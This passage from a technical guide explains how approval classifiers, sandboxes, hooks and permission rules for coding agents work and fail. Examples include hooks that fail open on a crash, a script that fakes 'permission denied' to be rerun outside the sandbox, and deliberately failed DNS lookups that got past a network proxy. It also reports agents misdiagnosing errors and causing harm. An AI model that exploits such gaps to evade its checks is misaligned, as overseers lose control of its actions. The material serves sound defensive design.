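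Anthropic also compared manually approved sessions with auto mode sessions, using sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. A model judged that 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested. But users chose their own modes and tasks, and the result depends on which sessions the safety systems flagged, so the classifier may not be responsible for the whole difference.

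The gap that AmPermBench found in file edits remains. According to Anthropic's documentation from November 2026, Claude Code still approves edits in the working directory without running the classifier, except for protected files. A team that keeps the state of a live system in project files should therefore add an ask rule for those files.

### Checking what a command does before keeping the result

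People, rules and classifiers usually judge a command before anyone knows what it will do. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, propose running the command before judging it. Their system, Caper, takes a snapshot of the agent's container, cuts off network access and runs the command while recording its system calls. It condenses the recording into a short report of files changed, connections attempted, passwords or keys read, and output produced. A model compares this report with the user's request. If the model approves, Caper keeps the changes and gives the agent the output. Otherwise, it restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

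One of the published cases is close to the running task. The user asked the agent to run a database migration with `make migrate`, but the script behind that command would also drop three tables. Auto mode allowed the command. Caper's report showed the database file shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes, and the model blocked the command. The agent then read the migration script, copied the database and ran only the migration, which left the tables intact.

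Wu and colleagues compared Caper with six existing systems on two benchmarks. The first, SABER, provides 682 development tasks in which the obvious way of doing what the user asks causes harm. The researchers built the second, YoloFS-Ext, which has 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking tool also destroys a file. Each task is paired with a safe version that has the same request and command but a harmless version of the tool, so blocking the safe version is always a mistake.

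| Approver | Harmful outcomes on SABER | Harmful outcomes on YoloFS-Ext | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.7% | 71.6% | – |
| Auto mode, with other companies' models | 14.8% | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| Caper inside Claude Code | 10.0% | 6.9% | 2.0% |
| Caper in the researchers' own harness | 6.7% | 7.8% | 1.0% |

The researchers tested auto mode with GLM-5.3-Flash as the agent and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna as the classifier, so the figures don't show how Anthropic's product performs as users normally run it. Comparing Caper and auto mode inside Claude Code is still fair because both used the same models. In that comparison, Caper's advantage is very large when a tool hides the harm and much smaller on SABER.

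In another test, running the command helped mainly because the approver no longer had to block harmless commands out of uncertainty. When Caper's model had the conversation but no report, it blocked 61.8% of the safe twins. When a model predicted the effects by reading the files involved, the approver blocked the same share, although harmful outcomes fell to 3.9%, lower than with real observations. With observed effects, the approver blocked 1.0% of the safe twins.

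The judgement also needs to come from something other than the agent. YoloFS, an existing system, shows the agent a summary of its changes after each command and lets the agent undo them. In 36 of the 102 dangerous tasks the agent undid nothing, and 33 of those 36 ended in harm.

Caper is fairly quick and cheap to run. Approving a typical command took 3.2 seconds, about as long as without the report, and the sandbox added half a second to an allowed command and a second and a half to a blocked one. Each SABER task cost about 1.9 cents, compared with 0.6 cents with no approval. However, Caper reduced the share of SABER tasks that the agent completed safely from 57.4% to 48.6%, because the agent more often refused or stopped to ask.

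Caper's designers produced these results themselves, running each task once. They also corrected SABER's scoring, though Caper had the lowest rate of harmful outcomes under the original scoring too. Neither benchmark includes a tool that detects the sandbox and behaves well until it is outside, or one that delays the harm. Caper reviews only shell commands, so it doesn't check file edits as the agent makes them.

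Caper can undo changes only inside its container. The `make migrate` example worked because the database was a file in the project. In the running task, the test database is a PostgreSQL server outside the agent's container. The migration couldn't connect to it with the network off, and if the network were on, restoring the container wouldn't undo the rename. For rollback to work, the developer would have to put a test server in the same container, and probably restart it after each rollback because a snapshot of the files doesn't include the server's memory.

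### Who approves what in the column rename

The developer doesn't need to use one approver for everything. For the rename, the following arrangement keeps the number of prompts low:

| Action | Approver |
|---|---|
| The agent's plan | The developer, before any edits |
| Editing code and tests in the clone | Nobody at the time, but the developer reviews all the changes before committing them |
| Commands that use `sudo` | A deny rule |
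| Other shell commands, including the test migration | The classifier, or a check of effects if the team has one |
| The production migration | The developer, in the deployment pipeline |

If the classifier misses a harmful command inside the container, the command can damage only the clone and the test database, which the developer can replace. A classifier that sometimes fails is therefore acceptable there, but not in production, where the shop could lose its orders because of one miss. Anthropic also recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production themselves. For that review, the developer reads one two-line script and hasn't already clicked through 50 other prompts.

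## Choosing what happens when a safeguard breaks

The arrangement for the rename relies on a sandbox, a rules file, a classifier and a person, and any of them can be unavailable when the agent needs an answer. The harness must then either refuse the waiting action, which is called failing closed, or allow it, which is called failing open.

### Refusal by default and safe states

Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, gave the classic argument for refusing. They recommended that a system grant access only where someone has explicitly permitted it, instead of allowing everything that nobody has forbidden. An administrator who forgets to grant a permission soon finds out, because a user can't work and complains, but a forgotten prohibition may go unnoticed until someone misuses the gap.

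Safety engineers call a machine "fail-safe" if the failure of a part moves it to a safe state, where it can stop without causing further harm. On most trains, air pressure in a pipe running the length of the train keeps the brakes off. If the pipe bursts or the carriages separate, the pressure drops and the brakes come on. They are designed this way because a runaway train is more dangerous than a stationary one. But many railways let the driver override a passenger's emergency brake in a tunnel, where stopping a burning train would make things worse.

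The right way for an electric door lock to fail also depends on the harm feared. The lock on a fire exit should open when the power fails, so that nobody is trapped inside. The lock on a storeroom full of valuables usually stays shut from the outside, because theft is the more likely harm there.

Refusing an action is usually safe for a coding agent because the files and database stay as they were. It is unsafe when they are already in a bad state and the action would have repaired them.

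### Five ways for a safeguard to break

| What breaks | If the harness fails open | If the harness fails closed |
|---|---|---|
| The sandbox can't start | Commands run with everything the agent's account can reach | No commands run |
| The classifier times out | The action runs without review | The action doesn't run, though it was probably harmless |
| A rules file doesn't parse | The agent works without its deny rules | The session doesn't start until someone corrects the file |
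| A checking script crashes | The command runs unchecked | The harness refuses every command that makes the script crash |
| Nobody answers a prompt | The action runs without approval | The agent does something else or stops |

Claude Code and Codex both fail closed when a reviewing model gives no usable answer. In newer versions, Claude Code can ask Anthropic's server to review an action as part of the session's ordinary model requests. Anthropic says Claude Code denies the action if the server returns no verdict, and can end the agent's turn after ten such responses in a row. Claude Code also blocks an action when it can't parse the answer from its own classifier. Codex has an optional reviewer for actions that need approval. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the action doesn't run if Codex can't build the reviewer's prompt, the review session fails, the answer doesn't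 parse or the reviewer times out.

Claude Code makes an exception for work that is already done. If the classifier is unavailable to review a second agent's finished work, Claude Code still delivers that agent's report to the first agent, with a note to verify the work. This is reasonable, because withholding the report wouldn't undo anything and would leave the first agent with less information about the state of the files.

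### When a checking script crashes

Claude Code's hooks, the user-supplied scripts that can refuse a call, mostly fail open. For a hook that runs before a tool call, Anthropic defines exit code 0 as success, 2 as blocking the call, and any other code as a non-blocking error, after which execution continues. A hook that exits with 0 and prints nothing doesn't approve the call, which still has to pass the normal permission checks.

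Most programs exit with code 1 when they fail, so a developer can easily write a hook that detects a forbidden command, exits with 1 and lets the command run. The Prompt Shelf, a third-party reference, quotes Anthropic's advice to use exit code 2 for any hook meant to enforce a policy. A hook that follows this advice can still let a forbidden command run if it crashes. For example, a developer might write `check_sql.py` to refuse any `psql` command that would drop a table, and split each command into words with Python's `shlex.split`, which raises an error on an unmatched apostrophe. If the agent passes `psql` several lines of SQL with a comment containing the word "don't", the shell may accept the command while the hook crashes with exit code 1, and the SQL runs unchecked.

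Other mistakes happen to fail closed. Bash exits with 2 when a script contains a syntax error, and Claude Code treats that code as a refusal. *Hook Exit Codes* warns that such an error can lock the whole session. If the hook covers the editing tools as well as the shell, the agent can't repair the script. Python also exits with 2 when it can't find its script, but a shell that can't find a program returns 127. Unless the developer chooses what happens, the result depends on the language and the kind of mistake.

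A hook can also be a web service that Claude Code contacts. According to armadillo-docs.pages.dev, which describes the behaviour as of March 2026, connection failures, timeouts and error responses from such a service do not block the action. A company that runs its policy check on a central server would therefore lose the check whenever that server went down. According to claude.nagdy.me, version 2.1.295 added an `onFailure` setting, which a developer can set to `block` so that a failed hook stops the action.

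On an older version, the developer can put a small wrapper around the check:

```bash
#!/bin/bash
timeout 10 python3 /opt/hooks/check_sql.py
status=$?
[ "$status" -eq 0 ] && exit 0
[ "$status" -ne 2 ] && echo "The SQL check broke (code $status). It did not judge this command." >&2
exit 2
```

The wrapper turns a crash or a ten-second delay into a refusal. The refusal includes a message that the check is broken, so that the model doesn't rewrite a harmless command to satisfy a rule the command never violated. If the wrapper itself is missing, the hook still fails open.

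Some hooks don't need to fail closed. If a script that formats `orders.py` crashes, the agent can carry on. And a hook that runs after a tool call can't block that call, because the tool has already run.

### Sandboxes that start with too few limits

A sandbox can break but keep running. The kernel may lack features the sandbox needs, or the sandbox may start normally but fail to apply some of its limits.

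*Codex CLI Permission Hardening*, a blog post, reports that before version 0.150.0, Codex's Linux and Windows sandboxes silently allowed access to a path when Codex couldn't work out which rule applied, for example on some network drives. According to the post, Codex now blocks access to such paths, as it already did on macOS. Tech Dev Notes' *Codex CLI 0.150.0* (2026) dates the release to 26 August 2026. The change is plausible but unconfirmed. The post cites another blog for it, not OpenAI's release notes, and describes the Linux sandbox as built on Landlock, although OpenAI says Codex moved to `bwrap` in version 0.115.

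OpenAI's commit messages, as copied in git.halfakop.ru's *Commit Graph*, say that when a machine's sandbox can't enforce the developer's limits on which files the agent may read, Codex refuses instead of silently granting wider access. *Codex CLI Guide 2026* (2026) says that since version 0.151.0 Codex also rejects a change of working directory that would weaken the sandbox.

OpenAI has continued to find restrictions that disappeared during a session. The notes for version 0.170.0, reproduced in Releasebot's *Codex Updates & Release Notes* (2026), list a November fix for permission updates and child threads "losing existing sandbox restrictions". This is the kind of fault Saltzer and Schroeder warned about, because the agent's commands all succeed and the user sees no problem to report.

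A faulty sandbox also makes Claude Code's strict sandbox mode more important. Without strict mode, an agent whose commands all fail inside the sandbox has a reason to retry them all outside it.

Codex's credential masking feature deliberately fails open. It gives commands placeholders instead of real passwords, as OpenAI's hosted containers do. The *Codex CLI Guide 2026* says that where masking is unavailable, Codex runs the command with the real credentials and shows a warning. The command may already have printed the password by the time the developer reads the warning. Masking was off by default in version 0.164.0. The rename doesn't need it because the container holds only the test login.

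### Rules that the harness can't read

If a missing comma makes a rules file unreadable, a harness that skips the file loses every rule in it. The developer will notice a lost allow rule because it leads to an extra prompt, but a lost deny rule for `sudo` has no visible effect until the agent uses `sudo`. A harness should therefore refuse to start when it can't read a file that may contain deny rules.

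*Codex CLI Permission Hardening* reports that since version 0.149.0, Codex immediately stops a session with an error if its configuration still names the retired `untrusted` approval policy. That policy required approval before every command that changed anything, so silently switching to the default would have removed prompts the user was counting on.

Similarly, a variable that turns off Claude Code's last prompt before deletions such as `rm -rf ~` has no effect until Claude Code has successfully read the organisation's managed settings. If Claude Code can't fully parse a command and the part it couldn't check might hide a deletion, it treats the whole command as a dangerous deletion, even when the word `rm` doesn't appear. This will sometimes stop a harmless command.

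### When nobody answers

In the terminal, Claude Code's auto mode gives the user two minutes to answer a prompt about deleting a critical path such as the home directory. If nobody answers, Claude Code denies the command and tells the model what to do instead, so an unattended session can continue with other work. After three unanswered prompts, it denies such deletions immediately until the user sends another message.

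In a non-interactive run, nobody is available to approve calls. Since version 2.1.302, such a run starts in Manual mode if no permission mode is set, and any call that needs approval is denied unless the developer has set up a rule or program to approve it. In earlier versions, some of these runs could start in auto mode, for instance because the user had turned telemetry off. Codex also fails closed when a request for network access is abandoned, according to a commit message listed by Navigara, a site that tracks code changes.

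A prompt can also wait for an answer, as it does in Claude Code when one of the user's ask rules applies. Waiting is safe as long as the agent isn't holding anything that others need. Suppose the agent reaches PostgreSQL through an MCP server that keeps its connection open. The agent begins a transaction, renames the column and then needs approval for its next statement. Until someone answers, the transaction holds its lock on `orders`, and no other program can read the table. If `idle_in_transaction_session_timeout` is set, PostgreSQL closes such a connection after a chosen time and rolls back the unfinished transaction, but the setting is off by default.

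### Stopping halfway through a schema change

PostgreSQL either completes the single-statement rename or leaves the old name in place, but the slower method can be interrupted at many points. Suppose the team has chosen the slower method and lets the agent manage the change. The agent has added `customer_id` and copied one million of the two million values when a colleague deploys the new version of `orders.py` too early. The new code reads `customer_id`, so half the orders appear to have no customer, and then the classifier stops responding.

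If the harness now blocks every action, the shop stays in that condition until the classifier recovers. The nearest safe state is the old version of the code, which reads the complete `cust_ref` column, and the agent needs one more write to restore it. The harness must therefore allow rollbacks even when the checks are down.

An exception that permits anything that looks like a rollback would be too broad. For example, dropping the `customer_id` column would reverse the agent's work but erase the customer numbers of any orders that the new code had saved only there. A safer exception permits one exact script, such as `./restore_old_version.sh`, which the developer has written, tested and made read-only before the change begins.

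In Claude Code, a narrow allow rule can provide that exception. Allow rules take effect before the classifier, so a rule for this one script works even during an outage, unless the user has chosen to send shell commands to the classifier anyway. The rule is also useful when the classifier is working. Anthropic's classifier blocks production deployments by default, along with `git reset --hard` and `git restore .`, which could discard uncommitted work, so an agent trying to undo its own mistake could easily be blocked. A person should also be able to run the script without the agent, in case the harness has failed.

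### Do refusals make people switch safeguards off?

The main objection to failing closed is that people who meet too many refusals will turn the safeguard off and lose all its protection. OpenAI says that before Codex had a sandbox on Windows, users there faced a similar choice between approving nearly every command and giving the agent full access. Many Claude Code sessions already start with permission checks bypassed, and Anthropic now documents several variables that turn off particular deletion prompts. This evidence shows that many users will accept less protection to get fewer interruptions, though it doesn't show how many disable a check because it broke.

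Rare faults can interrupt a surprising number of sessions. Suppose a check is unavailable 0.1% of the time and the agent takes 500 actions that need it. If each failure is independent of the others, the chance of at least one is:

`1 − 0.999^500 ≈ 0.39`

At least one refusal caused by a fault would occur in 39% of these sessions. Failing open would instead let through an average of one unreviewed action every two sessions. If one action in 1,000 is harmful, failing open would let through a harmful action about once in 2,000 sessions. A working classifier that misses 17% of harmful actions, as Anthropic's did in March, would miss one about every 12 sessions. For random faults, the objection is a good one, because failing closed causes many interruptions and prevents very little harm.

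But many faults aren't random. The apostrophe that crashes `check_sql.py` does so every time, so a check that fails open will always let commands of that kind through. Outsiders can also cause some faults deliberately. Codex's network proxy looks up a site's address before connecting, to make sure the name doesn't lead to a private network. According to Navigara's summary of a fix dated 27 March, Codex used to treat an address as public when this lookup failed, but now blocks the connection. Whoever controls a domain can usually control its name server, so before the fix they could have made the lookup fail.

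Faults can also last a long time. Anthropic notes that on Amazon Bedrock, a service that hosts models from several companies, classifier requests can keep failing until the customer's account has access to the right model. If Claude Code failed open there, the customer could work for months while auto mode appeared to be on but nothing was reviewing the agent's commands.

The effect of a fault also depends on how long it lasts. Over a 30-day month, 0.1% downtime is about 43 minutes. If that were a single outage, a one-hour session would have only a 0.24% chance of overlapping with it, but a session that did could lose most of its hour.

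### Retries and narrower fallbacks

Retrying the check handles brief faults. This is safe because reviewing an action doesn't change files or data, although repeating the action might. If failures were independent, a single retry would cut the share of interrupted sessions from 39% to about 0.05%. During a 43-minute outage, retries would only add delay, so they need a limit, such as three attempts within 30 seconds.

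After that, the harness can fall back to a different reviewer. When the usual classifier model isn't available from the provider, Claude Code uses another one, often the same model that runs the session. If Anthropic's server doesn't review a session, Claude Code sends its own classifier requests. If auto mode is unavailable when a session starts, the session begins in Manual mode, where the user approves actions.

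Asking the developer to approve commands when the classifier is down may be the weaker option. Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands, especially after many prompts, and an outage would send the developer many more. A better fallback for a long outage is to let the agent do less. Claude Code already does this in part, since it can read files and edit them in the project without the classifier. With a narrow allow rule for the test command, the agent could also keep running the tests in the container and finish most of the code for the rename while the test migration waited.

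For the column rename, the developer could choose these responses:

| What breaks | Response | What the agent can still do |
|---|---|---|
| The container or its read-only mounts | Don't start the session | Nothing |
| The rules file | Don't start the session | Nothing |
| `check_sql.py` | Refuse the commands it should have checked | Read and edit code, run the tests |
| The classifier | Retry for up to 30 seconds, then refuse | Read and edit code, run the tests |
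| The code-formatting hook | Show a warning and continue | Everything |
| The developer doesn't answer a question | Leave that part undone and list it at the end | Anything that doesn't depend on the answer |
| The pipeline's approval step | Don't run the production migration | Everything in the clone |

The developer needs a way to undo the production rename without relying on the agent or the classifier. Before approving the migration, the developer should store a second approved script in the pipeline. This script renames `customer_id` back to `cust_ref` and redeploys the previous version of the code. At least two people should be able to start it, in case one can't be reached.

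## Telling a permission error from other failures

The model receives an error message when a safeguard blocks an action, but also when a file is missing, a connection drops or the code has a bug, and these messages often look alike. Suppose the agent in the running task tries its migration on the test database and `psql` reports that it can't find the server. The sandbox may have blocked the network, the agent may have the wrong address, or the name server may have been overloaded for a second. Only the developer can fix the first problem, the agent can fix the second, and the third will clear by itself.

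### How the cause gets lost

A refusal usually passes through several programs before it reaches the model, and each can drop part of the explanation. Suppose the agent runs a Python script that tries to edit an old file in `migrations`, a directory the developer has mounted read-only. The kernel returns error number 30, and Python turns it into an exception with the text "Read-only file system" and the file's path. If the script catches the exception, prints "Could not save migration" and exits with code 1, the harness can pass only that message and the exit code to the model. Even the exception's text doesn't show that the developer made the directory read-only on purpose.

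Some functions fail without reporting an error, so the cause is lost. Python's `os.path.exists` can return false for a file that exists if the process isn't allowed to look inside the file's folder. The calling script then treats a permission problem as a missing file.

Harnesses have dropped information too. OpenAI's commit messages, as copied by git.halfakop.ru, show that Codex began giving the model a timed-out command's output only in September 2025. Until October 2025, Codex's sandbox denial messages showed the user only the command's standard error, so the user didn't see any explanation the program had written to standard output.

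### Unix error codes

The kernel reports a failed file operation with one of a fixed set of codes. Four of them account for most of the confusion about permissions:

| Code and message | Usual cause | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|
| `EACCES`, "Permission denied" | The account lacks permission for the file or a folder on its path | Landlock refused, or nobody marked the script as executable |
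| `EPERM`, "Operation not permitted" | The operation requires ownership or administrator rights | Seatbelt or seccomp refused, or the file is marked as unchangeable |
| `EROFS`, "Read-only file system" | Someone mounted the files read-only | The kernel made a damaged disk read-only to protect it |
| `ENOENT`, "No such file or directory" | Nothing exists at that path | The container doesn't include the file, the process is in a different folder, or the program that should run the script is missing |

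The same rule can produce different error codes on different systems. According to a comment in the code of *clash 0.5.1*, a program that enforces permission policies for coding agents, a refusal appears as `EPERM` when it comes from Seatbelt on macOS and as `EACCES` when it comes from Landlock on Linux. A read-only mount produces `EROFS`. An instruction such as "stop if you see 'Permission denied'" would therefore miss some refusals.

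`ENOENT` is the most misleading of the four because it makes creating the missing file look like the fix. The developer's home directory is deliberately left out of the container for the rename. An agent that looks there for a database settings file will get "No such file or directory" and may conclude that the developer forgot to set one up.

### Web services that hide what exists

Under the HTTP standard, a web service returns status 403 when it understands a request but refuses it, and 404 when it can't find what the caller asked for. The standard also lets a service return 404 to hide that something exists. GitHub does this with private repositories, so if the agent's token doesn't cover the shop's repository, the response is the same as if the name were misspelled.

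Amazon's file storage service, S3, returns 403 (Forbidden) for a file that doesn't exist if the caller isn't allowed to list the files there. GitHub may also return a temporary 403 to a caller that has made too many requests. An agent therefore can't tell from the status code alone whether it lacks permission or whether waiting would help.

These services' errors are vague for a good reason. If they returned 403 for private repositories and 404 for nonexistent ones, a stranger could guess names to find out which private repositories a company had.

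### Errors and silence from PostgreSQL

PostgreSQL gives each error a five-character code, which is more reliable than the message because the message can be in another language. Code `42501` means insufficient privilege. It covers both "permission denied for table orders", which a grant would fix, and "must be owner of table orders", which the agent would see if it tried a rename with the wrong login. `psql` prints only the message by default, but adds the code when run with `-v VERBOSITY=verbose`.

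A missing permission can also produce the code for a missing table, `42P01`. PostgreSQL groups tables into schemas, and a role needs permission to use a schema before it can reach the tables inside. Suppose `orders` is in the schema `shop`, which the agent's role cannot use. A query for `shop.orders` fails with `permission denied for schema shop`. A query for plain `orders` fails with `relation "orders" does not exist`, because PostgreSQL skips schemas the role cannot use when it searches for a table without a schema name. An agent that takes the second message literally might create a new, empty `orders` table.

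The production check for the rename has a similar problem. For a single rename, the `agent_check` login has no grants on `orders` and reads the new column name from PostgreSQL's catalogue. The catalogue's own tables list every column, but the standard `information_schema` views, which many programs use instead, list only columns the current role has some right to use. If the agent queried those views, it would get no rows for `orders` and might report that the rename had failed or the table was gone. `psql`'s `\d orders` command reads the catalogue directly and would show the column.

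Row-level security can block an update without raising an error. If a policy hides every row from the agent's role, the update returns `UPDATE 0`, just as it does when no row matches the condition. Scripts that copy values in batches often stop when an update changes no rows. If the team chose the slower method for the rename and ran such a script with a restricted role, the script could stop after its first batch and report success without copying anything.

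### Blocked networks that look like DNS failures

Before a program can connect to a named server, it has to look up the server's address through the Domain Name System (DNS). If a sandbox blocks the network, the lookup fails before the program tries to connect. The lookup functions have their own error codes, and on Linux a blocked lookup commonly produces "Temporary failure in name resolution". An agent may reasonably respond by waiting and trying again, but the sandbox will block the next attempt too.

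OpenAI ran into this problem with Codex. A February 2026 commit in *Agent IDE*, a published copy of the Codex code, describes an agent that tried to install a software package and got the error "Could not resolve host". According to the commit message, the agent could treat this as an ordinary transient failure and never ask for network access. OpenAI changed the model's instructions so that it treats the sandbox as a likely cause of such errors.

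But not every failed lookup comes from the sandbox. In *Sandboxed DNS resolution intermittently fails for external Postgres endpoints*, a Codex user reports that a command connecting to a PostgreSQL database sometimes failed in the sandbox with "no such host" but succeeded immediately outside it. The user suspected the sandbox, which is plausible, but some commands had also worked inside it, so an intermittently failing name server could have produced the same pattern. The user also worried about duplicated writes, because the agent couldn't tell whether an earlier attempt had partly succeeded.

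In the running task, `psql` could also fail to connect to the test database because of Codex's network proxy. According to OpenAI, when a developer enables the proxy, it blocks local and private addresses by default, even if the server's name is on the list of permitted domains. Turning on network access and adding the test server's name to the list may therefore not be enough.

### Tool errors in the Model Context Protocol

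If the agent reaches the database through an MCP server, that server also controls how much of the error reaches the agent. The protocol distinguishes a call that the server couldn't process, such as one naming an unknown tool, from a tool that ran but failed. In the second case, the server returns an ordinary result with the `isError` field set to true and a free-text explanation.

The protocol doesn't require the server to report the cause in a standard form. A database server could report a missing grant, a misspelled column and a lost connection all as "Query failed". If its developer forgot to set `isError`, the harness would treat the failure as a success, and the text would be the only sign that the query had failed.

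### How Codex looks for sandbox denials

Codex has code that guesses whether the sandbox caused a command to fail. After a suspected denial, Codex may ask to run the command again outside the sandbox, depending on the user's settings.

Early versions of Codex treated nearly every failed command as a sandbox failure and asked the user whether to rerun it outside the sandbox. According to a comment in the code, this could be wrong, for example when `grep` found no match. In August 2025, according to a commit message copied by git.halfakop.ru, users frequently complained about having to approve commands again after failures unrelated to the sandbox. OpenAI then stopped treating exit code 127 ("command not found") as a sandbox failure. Two days later it stopped offering to rerun commands that had timed out, since leaving the sandbox would rarely make them faster.

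A commit from October 2025, *bug: sandbox denied error logs* (jif-oai, 2025), replaced this with a more selective detector:

1. If the command ran without a sandbox or returned exit code 0, it wasn't a denial.
2. If the exit code was 2, 126 or 127, it wasn't a denial. The code's comments describe these as misuse of a shell command, permission denied and command not found.
3. If the output contains "operation not permitted", "permission denied", "read-only file system", "seccomp", "sandbox" or "landlock", in capitals or not, it probably was a denial.
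4. If seccomp ended the process with the signal for a forbidden system call, it probably was a denial.
5. Otherwise, it wasn't.

This is clearly better than the early versions, because a `grep` without a match no longer counts. Two invented cases from the running task show that it can still produce both false positives and false negatives.

A false positive can occur when the agent misses one use of `cust_ref` and a test fails with exit code 1. If the test log includes the address of the payment provider's test service, `https://sandbox.pay.example`, the detector finds the word "sandbox" and reports a denial. Running the tests outside the sandbox would produce the same failure, but with access to everything the developer's account can reach. The error "Permission denied for table refunds" would also trigger the detector, although PostgreSQL, not the sandbox, refused the query.

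For the false negative, suppose the sandbox blocks the network and `psql` prints:

`could not translate host name "testdb" to address: Temporary failure in name resolution`

None of the six phrases appears, but the detector would stop before checking for them anyway. `psql` returns exit code 2 when it can't connect, and step 2 excludes that code.

Other denials look even less like permission errors. In one case from the git.halfakop.ru history, Codex's macOS sandbox blocked a program from checking security certificates, and the program reported that it had failed to verify the website's certificate. In the forum post *Mojo compiler crashes inside Codex sandbox on macOS*, a developer traced a compiler crash to the sandbox blocking the program from reading the size of the processor's cache. The detector also searches for English phrases, so it would miss "Keine Berechtigung", the German version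 of "Permission denied".

A sandbox that can't start can be mistaken for one that has refused a command. In March 2026, Codex's bundled copy of `bwrap` failed on some Ubuntu machines with errors such as "setting up uid map: Permission denied", according to an OpenAI commit message. The sandbox caused the error, but it hadn't refused anything the agent asked for, so a narrower command would have failed too.

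OpenAI has since changed some of the surrounding code. A July 2026 commit quoted in Navigara's *viyatb-oai* (2026) makes Codex record each file denial with the sandbox type, the reason and, where available, the path. Codex can now find out which sandbox a remote machine used instead of guessing. According to the commit message, the record also includes part of the command's output, and denial behaviour stayed the same. The message doesn't mention the six phrases, so the current list may differ from the October 2025 list.

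### Checking the path as well as the message

A detector can be more accurate if it compares the failed operation with the sandbox's rules. *clash 0.5.1* extracts file paths from the error message and checks whether its policy allows writing there. On macOS, it first looks for denials recorded by the operating system and ignores any for operations its policy permits, because those must have come from another program's sandbox. The payment provider's address would not cause a false detection, because it isn't a file path next to a permission error.

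Without a system record, clash's diagnosis is still a guess. For example, file permissions on Linux stop ordinary accounts from reading `/etc/shadow`, which holds password data, even without a sandbox. But if a command tries to read that file and clash's policy doesn't allow writing to it, clash attributes the failure to the sandbox and suggests changing the sandbox's rules, which wouldn't help. Clash also looks only for full paths and two phrases, so it would miss "Read-only file system".

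### Why many alarms are false

If denials are rare, many of a denial detector's alarms can be false, as with the approval classifier's blocks. Suppose that 60 of 1,000 failed commands are sandbox denials. A detector that catches 90% of them raises 54 correct alarms. If it misfires on 5% of the other 940 failures, it raises 47 false alarms. Only 54 of its 101 alarms, about 53%, are then correct.

The table shows how that share changes with different invented rates:

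| Detector | Denials per 1,000 failures | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blames the sandbox every time | 60 | 60 | 940 | 6% |
| Catches 90%, misfires on 5% | 60 | 54 | 47 | 53% |
| Catches 100%, misfires on 5% | 60 | 60 | 47 | 56% |
| Catches 90%, misfires on 1% | 60 | 54 | 9.4 | 85% |
| Catches 90%, misfires on 5% | 300 | 270 | 35 | 89% |

When denials are rare, reducing misfires helps much more than catching the last few denials, which is the main argument for checking the path. The same detector is more trustworthy in a tight sandbox, where a larger share of failures are denials. OpenAI hasn't published these rates for Codex, so its position in the table is unknown.

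Mistaking another failure for a permission error can be a security risk if the response is to rerun the command without a sandbox. A malicious project could include a script that prints "permission denied" and exits with code 1. If the developer then approved a second run outside the sandbox, the script could do what the sandbox had prevented. A harness should therefore treat such a phrase in a command's output as a reason to investigate, not as grounds for giving the command more access.

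### When the agent assumes the wrong cause

The model also makes its own diagnosis, whatever the harness reports. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, studied where such diagnoses go wrong. They analysed 1,794 runs on 89 command-line tasks, using seven models in three harnesses, and 1,184 of these runs failed. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted an explanation of each failure, then two people reviewed the run and decided on the final labels. For each failed run, they identified the decisive error, the mistake that in hindsight led to the failure:

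| Cause of the decisive error | Share of failed runs |
|---|---|
| False premise: acting on an unchecked assumption | 30.7% |
| Missing knowledge | 24.0% |
| Neglecting a stated requirement | 14.9% |
| Sound plan, poorly carried out | 8.8% |
| External obstacle in the environment | 8.8% |
| Misreading a command's output | 4.4% |
| Ignoring evidence against an assumption | 4.1% |
| Acting before basic checks | 3.7% |
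| Other | 0.6% |

In one published example, Gemini 2.5 Pro had to create a shared folder at `/srv/shared` and set access rules for a group. It ran `sudo mkdir -p /srv/shared`, and the shell returned `sudo: not found`. The error only meant that the machine didn't have the `sudo` program, but the model concluded that it lacked administrator rights.

The agent's next command was `mkdir -p /srv/shared && sudo groupadd research`, which again produced `sudo: not found`. The shell runs the part after `&&` only if the first part succeeds, so this error was evidence that the agent had just created the folder. The agent nevertheless wrote that it lacked permission to create the folder. It eventually created the folder in the wrong place, inside its home directory. That directory was `/root`, which normally belongs to the administrator account, so the agent almost certainly had the rights it thought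 it lacked. Running `id` would have shown this.

In another example, GPT-5 searched for a project's Git folder and tried to move into the folder that contained it. The command printed nothing, and GPT-5 continued as if it had worked, building a whole website in the wrong place. The first visible sign of trouble came at step 23, when Git reported that the folder wasn't a repository. If the search found nothing, the command would have moved to `.`, the folder the agent was already in, and returned exit code 0, so checking the exit code wouldn't have caught the mistake. Running `pwd`, which prints the current folder, would have.

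Wrong diagnoses waste many steps. In 24% of failed runs, the agent noticed a problem after recovery had become unlikely but mostly repaired the wrong cause. These runs accounted for 39% of all wasted steps, with a median of 21 more steps each. Successful recoveries took a median of 5 steps, and failed ones took 12.

Errors were about as visible in successful runs (74%) as in failed ones (72%). But agents responded to at least one error signal before recovery became impossible in 92% of successful runs, compared with 37% of failed runs. Part of that difference may come from the method, because in failed runs the median gap between the decisive error and the point where recovery became impossible was one step, which left little time to respond.

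A second model didn't solve the problem. Zhao and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read partial runs and judge whether they were already beyond recovery. It recognised 18.2% of the unrecoverable runs when given only the task's name and 28.8% when also given the main requirements. Its alarms were usually right, but few came before the run became unrecoverable.

The 30.7% for false premises covers any unchecked assumption, not just misread permission errors, and the `sudo` case would also fit the label for misreading a command's output. Both reviewers worked from the same model's draft, which may have made them agree more often. The agents used models from 2025, so current models may make fewer of these mistakes. Still, Zhao and colleagues found that mistakes with information the agent already had, or could easily have checked, were the largest group of failures in all 21 combinations of model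 and harness. A short check before acting on a diagnosis is therefore worthwhile.

### Harmless checks, in order

A diagnostic check should only read, using the access the agent already has. Trying another login doesn't qualify, because if it works, the agent has already gone beyond its permissions. Rerunning a failed write outside the sandbox doesn't qualify either.

The agent can make these checks in roughly this order, stopping once it has identified the cause:

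1. Read the whole message and note which program printed it. `bwrap:` at the start of a line suggests a sandbox problem, while `ERROR:` from `psql` usually means that the command reached the database server.
2. Check the current account and folder with `id` and `pwd`. For a database, run `SELECT current_user, current_database();`.
3. Inspect the target. `ls -ld` shows a file's owner and permissions, and on Linux `findmnt -T` shows whether its mount is read-only.
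4. Look up the relevant rule in the sandbox settings, the harness's permission rules or the database's grants.
5. Try a similar read that should work. If every server name fails to resolve, a blocked network is more likely than one wrong address.
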